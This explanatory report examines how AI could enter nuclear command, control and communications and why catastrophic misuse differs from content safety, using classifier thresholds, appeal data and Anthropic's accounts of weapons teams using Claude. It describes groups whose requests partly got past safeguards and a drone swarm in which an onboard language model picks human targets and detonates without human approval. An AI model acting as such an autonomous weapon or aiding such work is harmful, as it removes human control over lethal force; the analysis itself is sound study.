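# Catastrophic misuse of AI in nuclear and missile launch, and how it differs from content safety

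## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI that contributes to mass death or to an irreversible military escalation. In the nuclear field, the fear is of a launch that should not happen. AI might mislead the people who decide, act in their place, or help someone build or aim the weapon. The user may be a terrorist or a government with full legal authority over its arsenal. This separates the subject from content safety, which is the work of stopping AI models and online platforms from producing harmful text, images or code. A filter on a public chatbot does not affect software that an air force installs in its own command post.

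The harm such software could do depends on where it is used. Every nuclear-armed state has people, sensors, links and procedures for detecting an attack, deciding on nuclear use and sending the order. The United States calls this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites estimates that the US version contains more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The US system has to ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise.

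### From sensor to weapon

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the US decision chain through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect the missiles first, because missile exhaust is hot enough to see from orbit. Large ground radars would then pick up the missiles in flight. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the polar routes, and others in Massachusetts and California scan the ocean for submarine-launched missiles. Coverage to the south is thinner because the United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Early warning consists of these sensors and the analysis used to judge whether an attack is under way.

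Software already raises the first alarm, generating an alert automatically when the processed signal passes a preset threshold for heat or for a ballistic path. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States this happens only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Defense Department guidance, issued after two false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, favours sources that rest on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one kind of fault is unlikely to affect both. Waiting for the second source takes time, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon. The requirement may also be relaxed under pressure, as Hays says satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

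The warning data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Programs calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases. Human analysts verify the output, but pre-configured software does much of the calculation because time is short. During the Cold War, the United States kept the command that judged warnings separate from the command that held the weapons, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

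If the warning holds up, a series of scripted conferences begins over secure links. In the first, participants assess the sensor data. A missile attack conference follows, with the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. They confirm the details of the launch and review the options. In a final conference, participants oversee the sending of orders.

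Only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans, authentication codes and secure communications. The president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and picks an option. The options usually come from plans the military drew up long before, though STRATCOM can also adapt plans to the crisis.

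The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it at the same time by radio, by satellite, and by very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long antennas. The very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive them without surfacing. Crews compare the message with sealed authenticators they already hold. Two people must act together at each critical step, and no one person knows enough to complete the procedure. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, which are electronic locks that open only with an authorised code.

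The checks after the president's decision confirm that the order is genuine, but not that the warning behind it was true. If a false warning convinced the president to launch, the order would still pass these checks. This is why so much of the debate about AI concerns the steps leading up to the order.

### Why the decision comes down to minutes

An intercontinental missile may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, according to Hays. Submarine-launched missiles, regional missiles and fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons may give only a few minutes. TWZ reports in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that the president would have tens of minutes at best to decide, and possibly far less.

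The president's time to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time taken by detection, assessment and opening the conference, and minus the time needed afterward to send the order and for the crews to carry it out. Hays does not say how long each step takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the steps before the decision take six minutes and the steps after it take another six. A 30-minute flight then leaves 18 minutes to decide, and a 15-minute flight leaves three. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may leave none.

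This pressure exists only if the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads arrive. Firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands is usually called launch under attack, though Hays calls it "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a reply after the first detonations. The alternative is to ride out the strike and retaliate afterwards. The argument for firing early is that land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, so a president who waits may lose them. But submarines, the most survivable part of the force, could retaliate hours later if orders still reach them. The United States deliberately does not say which course it would take. Commanders can recall a bomber but cannot disable a land-based missile after launch, so an error would be hard to undo.

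Hays reasons that if AI made the warning data clearer and more certain, the conference could last longer and include more people. He also cites experts who fear that automated aids at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation. Much depends on what officials would do with the extra time. They could use it to question the warning and call the other side, or they could come to expect a faster decision.

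### How other states differ

Russia, like the United States, has a vast, decades-old network that links hundreds of sites and platforms under a single decision-maker. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a strike on the leadership. According to Saltini and colleagues, China's system is much simpler and is not burdened by Cold War hardware, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan give control to collective bodies and keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises worries about single points of failure.

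To prepare for the loss of Britain's leadership, each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident submarines, with instructions to follow if all communications are gone. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. A letter of last resort removes one reason to rush a decision, because the prime minister has considered the response in peacetime and the submarine can carry it out long after the attack.

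### Four kinds of software

People use "AI" for programs that work and fail in different ways. The oldest kind follows fixed rules, comparing a measurement with limits that engineers wrote down. The same input always gives the same output, and an auditor can read the rule. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early warning relies on such software, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to operators for validation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, accordingly calls the present US systems semi-automated. Computers already processed air-defence radar data in the SAGE network, begun in the early 1950s, and by the 1970s software was picking missile plumes out of background heat for the warning satellites.

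A machine-learning classifier also sorts inputs into categories, such as missile or not a missile, but it derives the dividing line from examples instead of using one written by a person. It can find patterns too subtle for a hand-written rule. Its reliability depends on how closely the examples resemble the input it is classifying, and there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to answer questions and write. In a command centre it might condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page, or draft courses of action. Its errors are harder to notice than a garbled radar track because they are written in fluent prose. An LLM becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as databases, messaging systems or other programs, and let it pursue a task over many steps. An agent may already have acted on a mistake by the time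 a person sees it, unlike a classifier, which only gives the person a wrong label.

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI used in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded task. Planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they could predict and verify. Mishra and Reiner nonetheless expect general-purpose systems to take on more autonomous military planning within four to five years, with people still supervising.

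Decision support is software that summarises information, assesses a situation or proposes options while a person makes the choice. In an automated launch, a system fires, or passes on the authority to fire, when preset conditions are met, without a fresh decision by the national leader. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. Automation bias can weaken either arrangement, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt.

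### What the United States uses, develops and discusses

| Link in the chain | In use | In development or under study | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mishra and Reiner: fixed rules that identify launches and trajectories | Agahi: a machine-learning filter for false missile tracks. Hays: Missile Defense Agency trials of AI that tells trajectories apart in clutter | Agahi: matching a suspected launch against the infrared signatures of earlier ones |
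| Assessment | Saltini and colleagues: algorithms that characterise threats from merged sensor feeds. Mishra and Reiner: Pathfinder, a data-fusion tool at NORAD | Agahi: a Defense Innovation Unit plan to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Agahi: spotting a faulty sensor from its odd readings |
| Conference and decision | Saltini and colleagues: software that sets out options and consequences | TWZ: AI-enabled decision support at STRATCOM | Hays: near-real-time wargaming of an enemy's reactions. Saltini and colleagues: continuous re-ranking of strike options |
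| Sending the order | Saltini and colleagues: automatic composition of the message after a human decision | Hays: autonomous cyber-defence agents for critical military networks | TWZ: AI that picks the fastest and safest route for the message |
| Execution | Hays: two-person checks and electronic locks, with no AI named | Hays: none named | Hays: AI that helps authenticate orders and monitors the weapon's status |

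The evidence is strongest for detection and assessment. NORAD's data used to stay in separate systems, but Pathfinder now merges feeds from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner cite NORAD's own claim that operators now assess threats faster, but the claim doesn't address accuracy. The filter for false tracks is a Northrop Grumman product for the US Space Force that was in development in 2024. It is designed to use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi describes only what the filter could do if it succeeds.

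The public record on LLMs is much thinner. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3, but they acknowledge that they infer this from indirect evidence because much of NC3 is secret. OpenAI lets cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its reasoning models, and Anthropic has a classified project with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate its model Claude in the nuclear domain. Those arrangements are for research and evaluating risk, not for running a warning centre or issuing a launch order. Saltini and colleagues also expect a new Navy data link to use AI, although its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. Hays, writing six months later, states that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Neither work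 identifies an LLM in use in the launch chain.

However, AI may enter nuclear command without anyone explicitly deciding to put it there. Most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. The Pentagon is building a network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and uses AI to combine the data. The network is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers its core tools directly relevant to the nuclear forces. Software that an officer adopted for conventional operations could therefore affect the information a president sees when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

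Certification has a similar gap. The main warning satellites have passed a formal process that tests whether they perform exactly as intended within the nuclear chain, but newer constellations of many smaller satellites may contribute data without having passed it. The engineering is advancing faster than the answers to two questions Hays raises: how much weight this lower-quality data should have, and how to assure the safety of the chain once machine learning helps combine the data.

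### What commanders want from AI, and what they rule out

The 2018 US nuclear policy review did not mention AI directly. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner interpret this change as a sign that AI integration is gaining momentum.

Commanders ask for speed first. On a 2025 panel covered by TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command called it probably the most critical factor, given the volume of data that new networks will carry. In November 2024, Cotton gave the example of a president asking for a plan, and said he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Neuman also wants AI to choose how a message travels from the president to the forces, because some channels may be compromised and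 a human operator could not tell which. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force named predictive maintenance and cyber security as uses for AI.

That example fits a slower crisis, in which the president has time to ask for a new plan. In a launch under attack, nobody has a couple of hours, and the plans are already in the briefcase. Faster planning in a slower crisis would give the president more options, but it would also remove a delay that now gives people time to reconsider.

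The commanders all rule out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the same panel that a human, the president, will always make that decision. Cotton goes further in his Senate statement, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Taken literally, "informing" also covers early warning and assessment. TWZ summarized the officials' position more loosely as humans "in or at least on the loop". These are three different commitments, and only Cotton's would constrain most of the uses in the table.

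Neuman's remarks show how hard the broader promise would be to keep. He wants a person in the loop because an AI's output is only as good as its data, and corrupted data might go unnoticed. Yet he wants to automate the choice of message route because no person can do it. An operator who cannot work out the safest route would struggle to check the machine's answer in the time available. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could unintentionally bypass or exclude key decision-makers. He rates maintenance and diagnostics as low risk, and reserves the high-risk rating for strikes without human authorisation and launch decisions that rely on opaque models.

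Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of STRATCOM, has continued his predecessor's approach. At the command's 2026 symposium, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, he listed integrating AI alongside renewing the missiles, submarines and bombers. In an interview with the trade outlet DefenseScoop, which appears in Spanish in Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*, he said AI could help his staff run through decision cycles faster than America's adversaries. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that he told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that adversaries may use AI to speed up cyberattacks and targeting in ways that shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. An adversary's commander could make the same argument for using AI and give the same warning about the United States.

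## What separates catastrophic weapons misuse from content safety

AI companies and online platforms have a working method for limiting harm from text and images, and they apply parts of it to questions about nuclear weapons. Whether it could also protect a nuclear command post depends on how it works and why it succeeds.

### How content safety works

The method starts with a written policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version dated 12 November 2026 by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, forbids users to design, produce or operate nuclear weapons or their delivery mechanisms. It also forbids spam, plagiarism and erotic chat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, put weapons development on the same list as harassment and real-money gambling.

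The company then has to find breaches of its policy. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), automated systems scan activity, users send in reports, and staff may review what the systems flag. Some tools look for known material, such as images whose digital fingerprints match those of illegal ones. A classifier instead scores each conversation for how likely it is to break the policy. If the score is above a threshold set by the company, the system blocks the answer or sends the case for closer review. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

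In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic sets such a threshold for a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their experiments, they adjusted the threshold until the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their finished system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic. They first decided how many refusals users would tolerate, and that determined how much harm the filter caught.

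A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version of the filter that wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem came partly from gaps in the filter's chemistry knowledge. Until someone closes those gaps, the errors will fall on specialists, because their legitimate questions look most like dangerous ones.

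For nuclear weapons, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the warhead stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude and then gave the company a list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into a classifier that it compares to an email spam filter. On hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the other 5.2% of harmful conversations passed as benign.

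In real traffic, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, supplied the missing context and cleared them. The test was unlikely to predict these false alarms because relatively few of its prompts were harmless. Its published rates imply that about three-quarters were harmful, while almost all real conversations are harmless.

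### Appeal and correction

A company that finds a breach can warn the user, limit the account or close it, and the user can usually appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans in the first half of 2026, or about one reversal for every ten appeals. The January edition gives 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year. These totals don't measure dangerous requests, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from countries it does not serve.

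In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes or restricts content to give the user a specific reason and, as the European Commission explains, cite the law or term of service behind it. Platforms also send these statements to the Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, it showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Software alone made 43% of the decisions.

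Many contested moderation decisions turn out to be wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to independent bodies, which in the first half of 2025 overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

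Platforms mostly enforce their own rules. The European Commission found that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 applied a platform's terms and conditions rather than responding to reports of illegal content. But outsiders can see the results, because each service must publish figures at least once a year and the largest must do so twice. They use a template that the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says now allows comparison across platforms. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that these reporting duties also cover ChatGPT.

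Correction also has to work when a platform wrongly leaves something up. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, accepts such disputes, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users may find it harder to get an answer from the company itself. The campaign group CCDH posed as a 13-year-old girl and used OpenAI's European reporting form to report harmful content from ChatGPT. Nearly all its reports went unanswered, the group says in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one account make a small test, but it shows that a reporting form does not guarantee a response.

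### What counts as catastrophic misuse

A use of AI counts as catastrophic misuse if it contributes to a catastrophic outcome. For example, a false assessment produced with AI counts if it helps persuade a president to order a launch, even if a radar fault and a political crisis influenced the decision more.

In the nuclear field, catastrophic misuse can take four forms:

- An outsider asks a model for help in building or aiming a weapon.
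- An outsider deceives a warning system, so that a state believes an attack is under way.
- An authorised body relies on a faulty adviser, for example when a command staff accepts a wrong assessment from its own software.
- A state delegates the launch to a machine.

Developers define catastrophic risk somewhat differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. They currently cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company assesses nuclear threats under a separate framework. A case in which a command staff trusts a model's mistaken summary fits none of these categories well, since the model may not be misaligned and the staff may not be misusing it.

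"Misuse" usually implies a user who breaks a rule, such as an outsider who wants a bomb or falsifies a radar track. The word does not obviously fit an officer who reads a software summary as her superiors trained her to, or a government that lawfully orders an automated launch system.

AI companies object to some lawful uses of their systems, so legality can't be the only standard they apply. In its July 2026 principles for national-security partnerships, OpenAI leaves hard decisions about force to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law, but it refuses to support systems that remove human judgment over the use of force. Anthropic had already taken a similar position in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), where it supported all lawful national-security uses of Claude except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully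 autonomous weapons.

Another standard for misuse is whether the AI is fit for the task. OpenAI's principles require that AI be "reliable enough for the purpose". By this standard, a warning centre that relies on an untested model misuses it even if it breaks no law, just as someone misuses a ladder by standing on the top step. If the staff tested the model properly and used it as intended, but it still failed, that would be better described as an accident. Delegating launch to AI is harder to classify, because a government might do it deliberately, knowing the risks, in the belief that an automatic reply would deter an attack. Calling that misuse assumes the decision is wrong, which people still dispute.

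"Misuse" is still a useful name for a shared danger, as long as nobody infers from it that someone has broken a rule. People who make that inference may choose the wrong remedy. For example, a ministry worried about "misuse" may screen for intruders but not check its own advisory software.

### An output and a decision

Unlike content safety, which controls an output, nuclear safety has to control a decision. The table separates outsiders from authorised bodies because the two cases differ from content safety in different ways.

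| | Content safety | Outsiders seeking weapons help or deceiving a warning system | Authorised bodies using a faulty adviser or delegating launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs control | Text, images or code | A dangerous answer or a false input | The decision to fire and the advice behind it |
| Who acts | Mostly the public | Terrorists, criminals or hostile states | Officers and leaders with legal authority |
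| Reversibility | Often good: platforms restore posts and accounts | Poor once knowledge spreads or a state reacts | None once a land-based missile leaves its silo |
| Cases to learn from | Billions | Few real cases, plus invented tests | No nuclear war begun by AI; only exercises and simulations |
| Who can observe | Users, regulators and researchers | The AI company or the state that owns the sensors | Cleared staff and some official overseers |
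| Remedy | Appeal, restoration, a changed rule | Refusal, bans, independent sensors | Checks before the decision, more time, or no AI at that step |

The sentence "Twelve missiles will land in nineteen minutes" is harmless in a film script, but in a command post it is catastrophic if it is false and the staff believe it. A content filter cannot distinguish a true warning from a false one when the words are identical. Verifying the warning requires evidence from outside the text, such as data from a second radar.

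Content safety failures can also be irreversible. AI companies forbid their models to encourage suicide, for example, because a death can't be undone. But after such a death, a company can study the conversation and change the model before it fails another user in the same way. After a nuclear exchange, there might be nobody able to make such a correction.

The number of past cases also limits what testers can prove in advance. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million realistic trials without a failure. At the rate in the EU database, platforms make that many decisions in under four hours. A nuclear command has no real attack to learn from, so it has to test on invented scenarios, which may not resemble an actual crisis.

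Secrecy makes the problem worse. OpenAI accepts that its own visibility may be limited in highly sensitive environments. The Intercept (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract in February 2026, it gave the public no proof of the limits it claimed to have won. Official overseers have more access, but OpenAI itself warns that small teams with paper-era methods will find it nearly impossible to review systems that run at machine speed. In its principles, the company proposes audit logs and automated oversight tools for risky deployments. Some secrecy is justified because a published list of a warning system's errors would show an enemy how to deceive it, but secrecy also keeps independent researchers from finding those errors before an enemy does.

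### Where to set the threshold

The difference in stakes also changes when a system should block a request. Suppose its only options are to block or permit the request. Let *p* be the probability that permitting it causes harm, *B* the loss from wrongly blocking a harmless request, and *A* the loss from wrongly permitting a harmful one. Correct choices cause no loss.

Blocking goes wrong only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Permitting goes wrong only if the request was harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × *A*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to:

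*p* > *B* / (*B* + *A*)

The losses below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The last column gives the expected loss for a request exactly on the threshold, where blocking and permitting are equally bad.

| Situation | Cost of wrongful block | Cost of wrongful permission | Block above | Expected cost at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moderation | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
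| Possible help with a catastrophe | 1 | 1,000,000 | About one in a million | About 1 |
| Refusal also catastrophic | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

In ordinary moderation, the system allows a request unless the chance of harm is more than one in five. With a catastrophe at stake, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the system blocks almost everything that touches on the subject. Even a good classifier wouldn't help much. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 comes from someone who wants a weapon, and the classifier misses 5.2% of these people, as Anthropic's did in its test, then a conversation it clears still has about a five-in-a-million chance of coming from such a person. That is above the threshold, so the system would still block the conversation if every such user went on to cause a catastrophe.

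That last assumption is far too pessimistic. Most people who want a nuclear weapon will never get one, whatever a chatbot tells them. The formula should use the chance that the answer itself leads to the catastrophe. Suppose one user in 10,000 has bad intentions, one in 1,000 of those would learn something from the answer that they could not get elsewhere, and one in 100 of those would succeed because of it. The chance is then one in a billion, so the system should answer. Much of the disagreement about how cautious chatbots should be is about these intermediate probabilities, which are very hard to estimate.

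Cunningham and colleagues understandably set their threshold by a tolerable refusal rate, since they can count refusals but nobody can count the catastrophes that refusals prevent.

Missile defence, which also figures in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is an exception because refusing can be as deadly as permitting. If software declines to help intercept a real missile, a city may be lost. If it helps to fire at a false target, the interceptor might destroy an airliner, or the other side might mistake it for an attack. If each error counts as a million units of harm, the threshold returns to 0.5, as it would if both errors were trivial, but the expected harm is far greater. A system that puts the odds at 50-50 faces an expected harm of 500,000 units, and moving the threshold in either direction raises the expected harm.

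Better evidence or more time would reduce the loss. Content safety systems can often get both by adding a third option besides blocking and permitting, as Anthropic did when it sent flagged conversations to a second program for review. A missile crew with four minutes left may not have a third option. The crew can use the formula to decide which error to risk, but both errors remain unacceptable.

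### Five hard cases

One way to test the distinction is to ask whether a text would be dangerous in both a public library and a command post, or only in the command post. Filtering the text is a sensible defence in the first case, but in the second, the people in the command post have to control how they use it.

A novelist might ask an AI model for a chapter in which a submarine captain launches a missile by mistake. The chapter would be harmless to read and no help in carrying out a real launch. The company policies forbid developing weapons, and writing a story about a launch does not do that. Asking for a working warhead design to make the novel realistic would still violate the policies, because the design would also work outside the book.

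Suppose a student asks why submarines make deterrence more stable. Any textbook on the subject explains this, so answering adds almost no risk. The danger is that a classifier flags the question by mistake, as Anthropic's did with the news. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, which may reassure the student but leaves the question unanswered. Blocking it would be an ordinary content-safety error, even though the topic is nuclear weapons, and the student can find the answer elsewhere.

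A war game is harder to classify. A university class might ask a model to play a nuclear power in an imaginary crisis, and a defence ministry might send the identical prompt. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national-security purposes, so its rules treat the two users differently. The ministry's game becomes dangerous if planners treat the model's moves as a forecast of what a real enemy would do. By then the output may look like an ordinary report, and the mistake is that the planners rely on it too much.

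A list of strike options could appear in a novel. When a planner asks for the same list in a command post, it may shape what a president believes is possible, and a faulty list could leave out the option to wait. Anthropic's general policy forbids using its models for targeting, though the company can adapt its restrictions by contract for certain government customers. OpenAI does not rule out targeting but promises closer scrutiny of how near a system comes to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. Those are sensible things to examine, but they require knowledge of the command post, because the text of the request doesn't show how long the president has to decide or whether anyone will check the list.

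Missile guidance code is dangerous even as text, because anyone who copies it can use it. A model's refusal to write it therefore does some good, and users have already sent AI models requests of this kind. The policies clearly forbid this work, but it can be hard to recognise, because closely related mathematics steers satellite launchers and survey drones, and a programmer may show the model only a fragment. Anthropic offers verified professionals adjusted safeguards in some sensitive fields, such as cyber security and the life sciences. A similar arrangement for aerospace engineers would reduce wrongful blocks, but someone would have to judge who should have access.

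The library test therefore sorts most cases into content safety or catastrophic misuse, but it does not fully separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. Guidance code belongs to both categories, because a filter can address it but the harm could still be enormous.

### Two problems or one continuum

That overlap supports an opposing view that content safety and catastrophic misuse are a single problem that varies in severity. A company writes one policy covering both spam and nuclear weapons, and may use similar classifiers to enforce it. Safeguards for military use also include content-safety methods. OpenAI lists misuse classifiers among the oversight tools it might add to a risky government deployment. In describing its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI claims that other AI companies have relied mainly on usage policies as their safeguard in national-security work. This claim needs some caution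 because OpenAI was promoting its own contract, but it suggests that usage policies, first written for public chatbots, are already applied on classified networks.

OpenAI's head of national-security policy, Sasha Baker, has also described the difference as one of degree. In Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026), she says that an AI-driven mistake in defence can have "much greater" consequences, depending on the use. If she is right, a defence ministry could adopt stricter versions of platforms' existing methods rather than invent a new discipline. Treating the two fields as strictly separate might even do harm if it led military engineers to ignore what moderators have learned about classifiers and what they miss.

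The continuum view is right about outsiders who seek weapons help. Stopping them is content safety with much higher stakes, and better classifiers should help. The view is partly right about outsiders who deceive a warning system, since software can also check for suspicious inputs, although the attacker may be a state with years to prepare. It is much weaker when an AI adviser is faulty or the launch decision is delegated to AI. Platforms can tolerate an imperfect filter because they see billions of cases, outsiders can inspect the results, and users can get many wrong decisions reversed. A command post has none of these conditions, and a stricter threshold does not create them. A low error rate on a public chatbot is therefore some evidence that the company can stop people seeking weapons help, but very little evidence that a general can trust the same model's assessment of an attack.

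## Users who ask AI models for help with missiles and nuclear weapons

People have already used Claude, a commercial AI model, to work on missiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six conventional-weapons operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic does not report that any of them involved nuclear weapons, but they show what weapons developers ask a capable model to do.

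### Six weapons projects

The Yemeni case is the closest to missile launch. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, in place of the engineers who would normally program a missile's steering. Members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members asked Claude to help find out what went wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

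A small team in Russia, whose members Anthropic believes were freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones. They designed it to let an onboard language model choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human involvement. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The team said it had funding from the defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

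Two of the Chinese users were also developing weapons. One, a researcher with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, went through 12 versions of a program that ranks an enemy's radars, missile batteries and command posts for jamming or attack. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including an early-warning radar and a command bunker. The other, probably associated with a defence manufacturer, drafted a technical specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes. Anthropic thinks the intended customer was the Chinese navy.

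The last two users wanted equipment and information. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers and write tender documents for equipment with civilian and military uses. European export controls barred the direct sale of some of this equipment to Russia. In China, a defence intelligence writer with a team of three compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons and the firms that supply their parts.

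Anthropic says its own investigations found these users. In the Taiwan case, account data and messages flagged by its safeguards helped identify the researcher. The company banned the accounts and shared information with public and private partners. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas an AI company can see the work as engineers do it. But these bans came fairly late. The Yemeni group had already flown a rocket and built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

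In all four development cases, the users already had the hardware and some expertise with it, and Claude supplied labour, mostly programming. This differs from the usual fear that a chatbot will teach a beginner to build a weapon, and it is hard to measure because nobody knows how far these teams would have got without Claude. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk assess whether access to a model materially improves a non-expert's ability to plan an attack, compared with public tools alone. The six cases include no such comparison, and since these users weren't beginners, a test on beginners would not show how much Claude helped them.

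Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It chose the cases it considered most notable, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. It has policy goals too, such as protecting the democracies' lead in computer chips, which it argued for in a companion study of model capabilities published the same day. But a company gains little by admitting that its safeguards let some of a missile team's requests through. Anthropic's descriptions of what users asked for are probably more reliable than its judgments about who they were, since it could read the requests but often had to infer the identities.

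### Tests of targeting and weapons engineering

That companion study, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), compares several Claude models with open-weight models from Chinese developers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

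The first group of tests concerned finding people. In one, a model had to work out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. In another, it had to locate a person's home from a week of old Twitter posts, using a search tool. The second group concerned weapons software. A model wrote flight code for a small simulated drone, watched the result, corrected the code and tried again, with 12 launches per attempt. The drone had to hit a vehicle already marked in the first camera frame. The table gives the main scores from Anthropic.

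| Model or players | Photographs: median error | Posts: median error | Drone hits on a parked, highly visible vehicle | Drone hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% |
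| Best human players of GeoGuessr | 151 km | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

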